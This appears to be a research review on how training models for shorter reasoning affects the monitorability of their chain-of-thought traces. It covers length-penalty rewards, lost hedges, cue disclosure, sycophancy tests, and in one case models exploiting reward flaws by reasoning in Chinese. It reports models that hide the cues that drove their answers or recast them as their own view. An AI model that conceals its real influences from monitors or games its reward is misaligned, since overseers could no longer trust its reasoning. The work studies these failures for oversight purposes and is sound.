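People also judged the reasoning by its conclusion. They reported errors in 27 per cent of sound explanations when the conclusion conflicted with the benchmark's moral label, compared with 4 per cent when it matched.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested real reasoning traces on high-school graduates. The questions came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and participants could follow them but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and 25 people saw each type of explanation.

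| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, though the traces didn't help them reject mistakes. This result is more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion that they persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Only the arguments for and against produced a sizeable drop in accepted errors, and that seven-point difference could be chance because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements.

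A trace can mislead people most when they find it helpful. When people found the trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of answers but judged only 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly.

Training can make wrong explanations more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations from an 8-billion-parameter model at several stages of training, using language models as raters. When a rater had accepted a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem without an explanation, adding one from an earlier stage led to the correct verdict 72 per cent of the time. The rate was 60 per cent for explanations produced after training on preferred responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing had removed clues to the errors.

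When Zhu and colleagues made the hedging in explanations match the model's confidence more closely, raters were no better at judging the answers. Rewriting a mathematics explanation after comparing it with the model's other attempts did help, because the comparison exposed inconsistencies that weren't in the original explanation.

Even when the useful information is in the trace, people may struggle to find it. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025) found raw traces hard to read, and a visual layout helped them see the model's strategies and where it was unsure.

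## How does training for short reasoning change the words in a trace?

OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but it also takes more computation and memory. In a transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the computation for attention. Memory use also grows with every token. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, add that long traces slow down replies and increase carbon emissions, and that a company could lose money by trying to match a competitor's reasoning model.

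Asking a model to be brief doesn't always work. Arora and Zanette told a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces to answer mathematics problems in fewer than 256 tokens, and it wrote about 3,435 on average, compared with 3,815 when the limit was 4,096. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward short reasoning during training.

### How rewards favour short traces

Most of these methods start from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, written as C in the formulas below. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare three ways of adding pressure to keep the reasoning short.

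ThinkPrune sets a hard limit of L tokens and cuts off everything after it:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain the right answer, otherwise 0

The model gains nothing by shortening a response that already fits within the limit.

L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 3000 tokens", and subtracts a penalty for missing it:

reward = C − α × |target − length|

α sets the strength of the penalty. A trace that is too short is penalized as much as one that is too long, so a model given a longer target than it needs could increase its reward by adding an unnecessary "let me double-check".

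Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned from a reward that compares each response with the model's other responses to the same problem:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The reward for a right answer is 1 + β × length score, where β is the weight on length. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short, but it loses reward if its length score is negative.

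Suppose a model solves a problem three times, using 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. The range is 2,000 tokens, so the length scores are:

- 2,000 tokens: 0.5 − 0/2,000 = +0.5
- 3,000 tokens: 0.5 − 1,000/2,000 = 0
- 4,000 tokens: 0.5 − 2,000/2,000 = −0.5

Arora and Zanette's own reward also compares responses to the same problem, but it ignores the length of wrong ones:

reward = C × (1 − α × S(z))

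Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct response, and S is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since α is below 1, a correct answer of any length gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

The table applies all four rewards to the same three right answers, with settings chosen for illustration.

| Reward | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
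|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, limit of 3,500 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L1, target of 3,000, α = 0.0001 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Kimi k1.5, β = 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

ThinkPrune gives the longest response no reward because it cuts the response off before the final answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) includes a softer version in its comparisons, in which the penalty starts small at a lower length threshold and grows as the response approaches the hard limit.

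### What a self-check costs

None of these formulas includes a term for hedges or reflection words. Suppose, though, that the 3,000-token and 4,000-token responses are identical until the model has its answer, after which the longer one spends 1,000 tokens on a check that begins "Wait, let me verify" and confirms the answer. Under the Kimi reward, the check lowers the length score from 0 to −0.5 and the total reward from 1.0 to 0.9. Training will therefore favour the response without the check, which will remove the word "wait" as well.

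A check can still increase the expected reward if it corrects enough mistakes. In this example, a check lowers the reward by 0.1 whether the final answer is right or wrong, so it must raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. No check can do that on a problem the model already solves 95 per cent of the time. Training should therefore remove checks mainly from problems the model usually gets right. An overseer might want to keep some of these checks, since one that catches a mistake one time in fifty lowers the expected reward here but could be well worth 1,000 tokens before a medical decision.

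Arora and Zanette's results fit this pattern, although their formula is different. With α at 0.2, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 83 per cent shorter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 27 per cent shorter on AIME 2024. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on GSM8K and 4 on AIME 2024. Arora and Zanette suggest that the model wastes relatively more tokens on easy problems, because its response lengths vary more there in proportion to the average.

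Even a small β can put strong pressure on length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rescales rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which turns the Kimi rewards of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 into +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If β were 0.002 instead of 0.2, the rescaled rewards would be the same, because the three answers are all correct and their rewards differ only because of length. Arora and Zanette noticed this effect with their own reward and left out the division. When they put it back, responses shortened so quickly that accuracy dropped sharply.

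Developers can also shorten traces by accident. With no length penalty (α = 0), responses became 17 per cent shorter on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, and 11 per cent shorter on AIME. Arora and Zanette traced this to a popular software library that divides each response's contribution to training by its length. After they corrected this division, responses on both tests became slightly longer than before training.

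### Which words disappear?

In an example from Arora and Zanette, the original 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than a page when asked for 1 + 1, using "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" twice each. It mentioned that the sum is 10 in binary and 1 in Boolean algebra, but rejected both answers because the question was about ordinary addition. After training for shorter reasoning with α at 0.4, the model wrote a three-sentence trace with none of those words and neither alternative.

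Little of the missing wording expressed real doubt. Both uses of "maybe" introduced another way to confirm the answer, as in "Maybe I can use my fingers to check". Losing the alternatives is harmless here too, but it would matter if the question were ambiguous. This was also the strongest penalty tested, and it lowered MATH500 accuracy from 93.2 to 84.4 per cent.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, counted such words before and after training. They split traces into steps at words such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore". A language model labelled each step as progress or review and linked it to the earlier steps it depended on. The researchers then deleted review steps that led to fewer than two later steps or fell in the last tenth of the chain. The average number of review steps per trace fell from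 16.8 to 4.5, while progress steps stayed at about 11.

They trained two small models to imitate the edited traces, then to prefer right answers with less reviewing, and finally used reinforcement learning with a length penalty. On AIME 2024, "wait", "but", "hmm", "maybe" and "check" appeared less often per response, while "therefore" appeared much more often. The larger model's responses to these problems were 43 per cent shorter, and its accuracy was almost unchanged.

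This shows that training can greatly change a model's vocabulary without making its answers much worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of length penalties, because most of the change may have come from training on examples with the reviewing already removed.

The deletion rule can also remove useful alternatives along with useless checks. It keeps a check that finds a mistake, because several new steps usually follow, but removes one that only confirms the answer, because no new steps follow. In the jacket problem from the first section, the second reading of the discount also produces no new steps, because the model rejects it in the next line. If the language model labelled those two lines as review, the rule could delete them.

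Some of the deleted steps mattered to the answer. Yuan and colleagues had a model answer from 1,000 existing traces. It was right 98.95 per cent of the time with the full traces, 93.70 per cent with the edited ones and 73.60 per cent with traces simply cut to the same length. Careful deletion was much better than cutting, but it still raised the error rate from about 1 per cent to 6 per cent.

### A lower count or a lower rate?

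A shorter trace will usually contain fewer "waits" because it contains fewer words. Researchers also need the rate per token to tell whether the model's style has changed. In this invented example, both trained models write fewer "waits", but only one uses the word less often per token.

| | Tokens | "Waits" | "Waits" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,000 | 20 | 5 |
| After training, same style | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
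| After training, new style | 2,000 | 4 | 2 |

If only the count of "wait" falls, the word may still mean roughly what it did before, and a monitor sees fewer instances of it. If the rate falls, the model has changed when it uses the word, and earlier findings about what "wait" indicates may no longer apply.

Yuan and colleagues report counts per response, not rates. The larger model's responses became 43 per cent shorter, so if its count of "wait" had also fallen by 43 per cent, the word's rate would not have changed. The result for "therefore" is clearer, because its count rose while responses got shorter, which means its rate must have risen too.

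Comparing traces of similar length is one way to account for length. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this for right and wrong answers, using keywords to count how often a model backtracked. In almost all cases, traces with right answers contained fewer backtracks than similarly long traces with wrong answers. Researchers could use the same method to compare a model's traces before and after training.

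Training can also reduce backtracking while making traces longer. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared two ways of training a model on 80 problems, with 100 attempts at each. The version trained to imitate worked solutions wrote longer traces than the original model, but in correct attempts it backtracked an average of 10.4 times, versus 12.9 for the original. It had apparently copied the wordiness of the examples but not any corrections they contained.

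The version trained with reinforcement learning backtracked about as often as the original overall, but 20.6 times in correct attempts. The paper's interpretation is that the model puts more effort into problems it can solve. Alternatively, the trained model may have solved harder problems, which need more backtracking, so its correct attempts would not be comparable with the original model's. Even a change in a word's rate can therefore reflect a change in which problems are in the group.

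### How much of the missing text came after the answer?

Word counts also don't show whether the missing text was still affecting the answer. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) tested this by repeatedly interrupting Qwen3.5-9B and a version of it trained to be concise. In each of two training rounds, the model wrote four solutions to each of about 3,000 problems, and Lorup trained it on the two shortest correct ones, without a length penalty. About 9 per cent of the training examples were instead answers the model worked out after reading its own four attempts.

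To find out when an answer stopped changing, Lorup ended the reasoning after every 2,048 tokens, added "The final answer is", and let the model complete the sentence. Suppose a 12,000-token trace for the jacket problem produced these forced answers:

| Tokens so far | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 8,192 | 10,240 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in euros | 80 | 75 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The model first gave its final answer at 4,096 tokens but then switched to a different one. From 8,192 tokens onwards, every forced answer matched the final one, so the last 3,808 tokens, or 32 per cent of the trace, made no difference to the result.

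For the original Qwen model, this share was 54 per cent on a set of 1,276 hard problems and 64 per cent on a more varied set of 2,275. Concise-9B's cuts came mostly from this part of the trace. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for both sets combined.

| Part of the trace | Qwen3.5-9B | Concise-9B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer stopped changing | 5,137 | 4,538 | −12% |
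| After the answer stopped changing | 7,506 | 3,692 | −51% |
| Whole trace | 12,643 | 8,229 | −35% |

Of the 4,414 tokens saved, 3,814 (86 per cent) came from the later part. The exact share is uncertain because a trace too short for any forced answers counts as having no later part, and Concise-9B wrote about twice as many such traces. But when Lorup considered only problems where both models finished normally and wrote at least 4,096 tokens, the share was 93 per cent.

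The training barely reduced accuracy at a limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens. Concise-9B answered 82.0 per cent of 8,983 new problems correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the original. When Lorup let unfinished traces continue to about 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, although the plausible range runs from 1 to 49. Fifteen of the 25 were among just 279 competition mathematics problems, where very long reasoning sometimes still leads to the right answer.

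These savings depend on how much a model writes before training. The same training shortened the responses of Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much less than Qwen, by only 1 to 4 per cent.

### Which doubts did the training remove?

Lorup's study did not count hedges or reflection words in either part of the trace, so its results don't establish that Concise-9B lost only the "recall" kind of "wait", which introduces a check of an answer the model already favours.

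Even the overall rate of such words could have risen or fallen without any change in how readily the model expressed doubt at a given stage of its reasoning. Suppose both models wrote 6 reflection words per 1,000 tokens before the answer stopped changing and 3 per 1,000 afterwards. Using the lengths in the table, the average count would fall from about 53 to 38, but the rate over the whole trace would rise from 4.2 to 4.7 per 1,000 tokens, because the later part, with fewer reflection words, shrank the most. If the later part had the higher rate instead, the overall rate would fall.

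The earlier part of the trace also changed. Concise-9B got 930 of the hard problems right, while the original model got 866 right when interrupted at the lengths where Concise-9B stopped. Part of this gap arises because the interruption puts the original model at a disadvantage, but Lorup estimates that a gap of 45 problems remains after allowing for that. Concise-9B therefore seems to reach some answers more directly, possibly by exploring fewer alternatives.

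The text after the answer stops changing may be more than repetition, because that point is only visible in hindsight. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, its accuracy on the hard problems fell by 9.2 points, so the model often held an answer for thousands of tokens and then corrected it. A reader can't easily find the point from the wording either, because in half of the original model's traces on the hard problems, the model reached the end of its reasoning without having explicitly stated its final answer and stuck to it.

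Text written after the answer stops changing may also help a monitor, even if it doesn't help the model. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the original model did 59 per cent of its reasoning after that point. If it wrote "maybe I misread the question" there and then kept its mistake, removing the sentence would not affect accuracy, but a reader would lose a reason to check the answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to count expressions of doubt before and after the answer stops changing, separately for right and wrong answers.

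## Does shorter reasoning hide what influenced an answer?

A model that learns to write less could leave out the reason for its answer. Guan and colleagues list length penalties as one reason to expect monitorability to decline, and OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor supports this expectation. But researchers who trained models to be brief and then examined their traces got conflicting results.

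Most of these experiments plant a cue in the question, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether the model mentions the cue's influence in its trace. They don't measure expressed uncertainty. A model can write "The professor says C, so I'll choose C" without a hedge, or "maybe B, maybe C" without mentioning the professor. Training could remove one kind of wording and keep the other, so the results are only indirect evidence about hedges.

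### Shorter traces often predict a model's decisions less well

In the broadest comparison, Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with three of the rewards from the previous section: ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's target length and the Kimi reward for being shorter than other attempts. They used L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave five shortened versions of each model. The training problems were all competition mathematics, but traces on general-knowledge questions became shorter too.

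To measure faithfulness, they used seven decision tasks, such as predicting from a patient's description whether the patient has diabetes. Three other language models saw the trained model's answer for one patient and predicted its answer for a similar one, first without the trace and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provided:

faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

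For the original Olmo model, the trace raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2 to 77.9 per cent. That is a gain of 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, which gives a faithfulness of 38.4 per cent.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 shortened versions. L1 made Olmo's traces about 70 per cent shorter and roughly halved its faithfulness score, to about 21 per cent. But ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42 per cent without a significant loss of faithfulness, and the Kimi reward shortened them by 65 per cent while the score rose from 29.8 to 33.1.

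Most of the loss in faithfulness came from less consistent answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, nobody can correctly predict a single answer more than 60 per cent of the time, however good the trace is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each question ten times to find this ceiling. In eight of the 11 versions with lower faithfulness, they attributed more than half of the loss to a lower ceiling. Across all 15 versions, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. The strong correlation with consistency is partly built into the measure, because inconsistent answers directly limit the score.

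On the diabetes task, the original Olmo model said "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for 99 per cent of the others. Its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. With L1's 1,000-token target, it said "yes" for 91 per cent of the diabetic group, about half of the prediabetic group and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 99.4 to 83.5 per cent, and faithfulness fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. The traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

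Agreement between repeated answers is one measure of a model's internal confidence, so a model that has become less consistent should hedge more. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test whether the wording became more hesitant, but if a trace names the same main factor as before, readers get little warning that the model no longer follows that factor reliably.

### What the original traces already missed

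Some of the loss came from the traces themselves, in cases where the model gave the similar patient a different answer. Even before training, reading the trace made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate in these cases. After training, their accuracy fell by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 versions.

The original Olmo model was given the case of a woman with prediabetic glucose and a low genetic risk of diabetes. It wrote in its trace that she belonged to a high-risk population and that the combination was "a bit conflicting". It then disregarded genetic risk and answered "no" with high confidence because glucose was "the main determinant". For an otherwise identical woman with medium genetic risk, it answered "yes". All three predictors that were given the first trace predicted this second answer incorrectly, and all three that were not given it predicted it correctly.

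The doubt the model expressed pointed to the factor that later changed its answer, while its confident conclusion misled the predictors. One case can't establish a pattern, but it shows what a reader could lose if training removed the doubt and kept the conclusion.

### Sycophancy stayed visible, but medical cues faded

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, using cues that pushed the model towards a particular answer. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read only the trace and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score was the g-mean² described earlier.

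One set of questions tested *sycophancy*, or adapting an answer to please the user. For example, a user asks whether clean-energy tax credits are good economic policy, and a profile, an email or a browsing history reveals the user's politics. None of the models with shortened reasoning scored more than 0.08 below its original, although traces were up to 70 per cent shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's profile, with wording such as "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects".

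The other set was 150 medical exam questions with a misleading sentence added, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". For most of the shortened models, the score fell by 0.1 or less. With L1's 512-token target, however, it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B.

The paper suggests that a faithful explanation needs more words on some tasks than on others, since a diagnosis may take thousands of tokens to explain. That can't fully account for the medical result, because stating that colleagues' opinion decided the answer takes only one sentence. A more likely reason is that a medical question always offers clinical facts that can justify the answer, whereas the user's views are a natural part of the discussion when a user asks for advice.

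In both tests, the monitor's instructions included the exact cue to look for. Someone checking a deployed model usually doesn't know which sentence in a long prompt might have swayed it, so detection would probably be harder in practice.

### Two ways a cue disappeared

Sometimes the shortened trace omitted the cue. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 6 per cent before training and in 40 per cent after training with the 512-token target. One question described a 15-year-old with muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery. The correct treatment was dantrolene, but the added sentence favoured cyproheptadine, and both versions of the model chose it. The original model's trace gave the added sentence as the reason, while the shortened trace gave only a clinical argument.

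In other traces, the cue still appeared, but as agreement with the model's own view. One Qwen3-4B trace included the words "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect", as if the model had reached C before considering their answer. Such cases rose from 11 to 37 per cent of responses that gave the cued answer.

The colleagues' opinion influenced the model more after training, although the traces presented it less often as a reason. Adding the opinion raised the chance of the cued answer by 21 percentage points in the original Qwen3-4B and by 31 points in the version with the 512-token target. Several other versions of Qwen3-4B and Olmo trained to reason more briefly also became more susceptible to the medical cues, but training did not make any of the models noticeably more sycophantic.

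Omitting a cue is worse than recasting it, because a reader can still find a recast cue. The scoring doesn't reflect this difference, because the monitor's instructions counted a cue as detected only if it had meaningfully influenced the answer, not if the model had merely used it to check a conclusion it had already reached. A reader who treated every mention of colleagues as a warning would have missed fewer of these cases but raised more false alarms.

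### A length penalty that increased disclosure

A 2026 experiment by two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, produced the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems with the reward from Arora and Zanette that favours short correct answers. They then asked the models 5,000 general-knowledge questions, with and without a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion.

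The analysis included only answers that switched to the hinted option, and a trace counted as faithful if it used the hint as a reason for that choice. Faithful traces became more common as the penalty became stronger and as training continued. Across models and training stages, the increase was roughly proportional to how much training had shortened answers to a separate set of mathematics problems.

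A simple explanation would be that the model discloses hints more often in traces of certain lengths, and the penalty produces more traces of those lengths. In an invented example, a model discloses the hint in 60 per cent of short traces and 40 per cent of long ones. If half its traces are short, the overall rate is 50 per cent. If training makes 90 per cent of them short and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 58 per cent. If the observed rate after training were 70 per cent, the change in length would explain 8 points of the 20-point rise and leave 12 unexplained.

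The researchers did this calculation for Qwen3-4B. With the strongest penalty, the change in trace lengths left about 59 per cent of the increase in disclosure unexplained. Traces of the same length disclosed the hint more often after training with the penalty than before, and the researchers found no convincing reason for this.

They also asked each model afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input to its decision. To guard against a habit of answering "yes", they asked a second version in which "no" meant that the hint had been significant. When the trace had mentioned the hint, the model trained with the penalty answered that it had relied on the hint more often than the original model did. The difference remained when both models answered questions about the same trace, written by the original model.

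A model can switch to the hinted option by chance, and the researchers did not adjust their measure for this, although g-mean² does. If the penalty changed how often answers switched at random, the share of disclosures would change even if the models were no more open about real influence.

Shortening also had effects that the hint test could not detect. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked it to count the errors. Accuracy fell from 94 to 84 per cent after training with the penalty. In half of the wrong answers, the model had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. In a separate test, the model had to reorganise some code and return all of it, but it often left out later parts that needed no changes. A judge reading the traces found no sign of the decision to omit them. The hint test would have missed these omissions because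 no planted cue caused them.

### Does mentioning a hint count as disclosure?

The MATS researchers also retested the models from Arora and Zanette, whose hint test had suggested that length penalties make traces less faithful. That test searched the traces for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The MATS researchers instead used a language model to check whether each trace contained a statement that the answer depended on the hint. By this measure, faithfulness rose as the length penalty increased.

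A keyword search and the stricter measure give different results for traces that mention the hint and then claim to set it aside, for example "the professor thinks it's A, but I should work this out for myself". If the model then switches to A, the keyword search counts the trace as disclosure and the stricter measure doesn't. In this invented set of 100 traces that all followed a hint, the two measures move in opposite directions.

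| What the trace does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 20 | 35 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to set it aside | 60 | 15 |
| Doesn't mention the hint | 20 | 50 |
| **Mentions the hint (first two rows)** | **80** | **50** |
| **Depends on the hint (first row)** | **20** | **35** |

After the training in this example, fewer traces mention the hint, but more contain an explicit admission that it influenced the answer. Which change matters more depends on the monitor. A monitor that investigates every mention of a professor flags 30 fewer cases after training, while one that acts only on an explicit admission flags 15 more.

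The choice of measure probably explains most of the conflict, since the MATS researchers reproduced nearly all of the earlier results when they counted mentions. But they first had to try different positions for the hint, because moving it from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end changed the rates considerably. A disclosure rate from one hint in one position is therefore hard to generalise.

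They also considered the smaller of the two models, with 1.5 billion parameters, too weak to be informative. Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty made the model's answers to MATH500 problems 68 per cent shorter, but accuracy fell from about 85 to 73 per cent. A change in its traces could therefore come from damage to the model as well as from brevity.

### What happened to "wait"?

The MATS experiment is especially useful here because it measured reflection words and disclosure in the same models. It measured the rate of "wait" per token, not the raw count.

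The rate of "wait" fell during training on mathematics. For a typical problem, the longest correct answer had a higher rate of "wait" than the shortest one, so rewarding short answers also discouraged the word. This supports the argument in the previous section that a length penalty can change a model's style without targeting any particular words.

On the general-knowledge questions, however, models trained with and without the penalty used "wait" at about the same rate overall in answers that followed a hint. Among short traces, the model trained with the penalty used it more often. The researchers compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when data are split into groups. But the fall occurred on mathematics and the rise on general knowledge, so the penalty may have affected the two kinds of question differently.

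In this case, "wait" became rarer in mathematics while admissions of relying on a hint became more common on other questions. A decline in "wait" on training problems is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will disclose elsewhere.

Within a single model, Qwen3-4B trained without a penalty, traces with more "waits" still disclosed the professor's hint more often than other traces of similar length. From reading such traces, the researchers suggest that the model sometimes goes back and forth between the correct answer and the hinted one until it cites the hint to choose between them. If so, the disclosure came from a conflict visible in the trace, and "wait" marked where the model switched answers. The researchers tested this link with only one type of hint and did not show that adding or removing "wait" would change disclosure.

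### Two other tests of length penalties

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, predicted that length penalties would make reasoning traces harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann's team confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing traces above a fixed length. This shows that a penalty can have this effect, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

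*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. In one exception, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe, models learned to exploit flaws in their reward while reasoning in Chinese. A likely explanation is that Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by spaces would find very few.

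A monitor that reads Chinese could still follow such a trace, but a search for English words like "maybe" or "wait" would find none. The measured hedging rate would fall to zero even if the model expressed as much doubt as before.

### Task, measure and degree of compression

The experiments tested different things, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Task | What the researchers measured | Result after shortening |
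|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Decisions about similar cases | Whether the trace helps predict other answers | Worse in 11 of 15 versions |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Advice to a user with known views | Whether the trace links those views to the answer | Little change |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Medical questions with a misleading cue | Whether the trace treats the cue as an influence | Much worse with the 512-token target |
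| Arora and Zanette | Questions with a hint | Whether the trace mentions the hint | Worse |
| MATS researchers | Questions with a hint | Whether the trace gives the hint as a reason | Better |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Toy tasks | Monitorability | Worse |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Training with a word-count penalty | Monitorability | No consistent change |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces (a correlation of 0.68) than on their final length. For example, Olmo trained with the 512-token target wrote longer traces on the medical questions than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen's 0.83.

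This helps to reconcile their results with those of the MATS researchers, whose strongest penalty cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15 per cent of its original length. In the comparison by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the Kimi reward cut a related Qwen3-4B model's output to about 16 per cent on MATH500 without a large loss of monitorability, while the 512-token target cut it to 8 per cent and did cause a large loss. The MATS researchers also found that disclosure was highest at a certain trace length and lower in shorter or longer traces, so they thought stronger compression might reverse their result.

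Compression does not fully explain the loss of monitorability. The 512-token target cut Olmo's reasoning on MATH500 to 24 per cent of its original length, a milder reduction than in the 15 and 16 per cent cases above, but Olmo's monitorability on the medical questions still fell by more than 0.2. All three models trained with this target also became much less accurate, solving 68 or 69 per cent of the MATH500 problems compared with 89 to 92 per cent before training. With the Kimi reward, accuracy stayed within two points of the original. Unlike the Kimi reward, the target also requires every prompt to include an instruction about how long to think. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a short trace from the effects of this instruction and of a generally weaker model.

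*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that allowing longer responses during reinforcement learning could reduce gains in monitorability, even when it improved performance. It also found lower monitorability on harder tasks, so comparing a short-reasoning model on easy questions with a long-reasoning model on hard ones could be misleading about the effect of shortening the reasoning.

Shortening reasoning moderately, while preserving accuracy, seems to carry a fairly small risk of hiding a known type of cue. The evidence is too narrow to extend this to misconduct by agents. Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked for models to use in a test where an agent pursues a hidden task during a long assignment, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the assignments reliably enough.

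No one has yet measured whether shortening the reasoning removes expressions of doubt. A shortened trace could pass the sycophancy test by naming the user's politics in its opening line, even if it had lost every "maybe" and every rejected alternative. The MATS researchers have published their models' traces from the hint test, with a judge's verdict on whether each one mentions or depends on the hint. Counting the hedges and alternatives in those traces, at matched lengths, would show whether the penalty removed expressions of doubt while disclosure increased.

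## Do hedge counts still work on terse traces and summaries?

If training for brevity removes expressions of doubt, *SELFDOUBT* is the method most at risk, because its first stage accepts an answer immediately when the trace contains no hedges. In the original experiment, 96.1 per cent of those answers were right. But a trace can lack hedges either because the model was confident or because it writes tersely, and counting hedges can't distinguish these cases.

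The terse trace for the jacket problem in the first section reached the right answer of 75 euros. A model could get it wrong just as briefly:

> Up 25%, down 25%: cancels. Answer: 80 euros.

Neither trace contains a hedge, so the rule accepts both answers. The longer trace in the first section considers both prices and chooses the right one, but it contains three hedges, so it goes to the second stage.

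### How quickly the rule breaks down

Overall accuracy in the *SELFDOUBT* experiment was 80.5 per cent, or 805 right answers per 1,000 traces. About 254 of those 1,000 traces would have no hedges, and 244 of the 254 would lead to right answers. The other 746 would contain hedges, and 561 of them (75 per cent) would lead to right answers.

Suppose the model learns to write more tersely, and the hedges disappear from a random 40 per cent of the hedged traces while the answers stay the same. Another 298 traces now have no hedges, and about 224 of them led to right answers. The first stage then accepts 552 answers instead of 254, and 468 of them are right, so its accuracy falls from 96 to 85 per cent.

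| Hedged traces that lose their hedges | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 10 | 96% |
| 20% | 403 | 47 | 88% |
| 40% | 552 | 84 | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 80.5% |

Removing the hedges from a fifth of the hedged traces lowers accuracy by about 8 points, and removing them from another fifth lowers it by only 3.5 more. Even a slight change in style could therefore make the rule much less accurate.

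The damage would be hard to notice from the outside. Before the change, the full rule accepts 707 of the 1,000 answers and sends 293 to a reviewer. If the second stage treats the remaining hedged traces as before, the rule now accepts about 824 and sends 176 to the reviewer. A manager might welcome the lighter workload, even though the number of wrong answers accepted rises from 73 to 122.

Also checking the model's stated confidence when a trace has no hedges would catch some of these errors, but probably not the worst ones. In the original experiment, stated confidence averaged 98 per cent across the eight unhedged answers that the annotator judged to be clear mistakes.

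Real training wouldn't remove hedges at random, and the accuracy of the accepted group depends heavily on which traces lose them. It would rise to 98 per cent if all 298 stripped traces had right answers, and fall to 65 per cent if they included all 185 hedged traces with wrong answers. Length rewards tend to shorten reasoning most on easy problems, which is a reason to expect a better result than in the random case. If nine in ten stripped traces had right answers, for example, the accepted group would be 93 per cent accurate. Its error rate would still be nearly twice the original, and the group would be more than twice as large.

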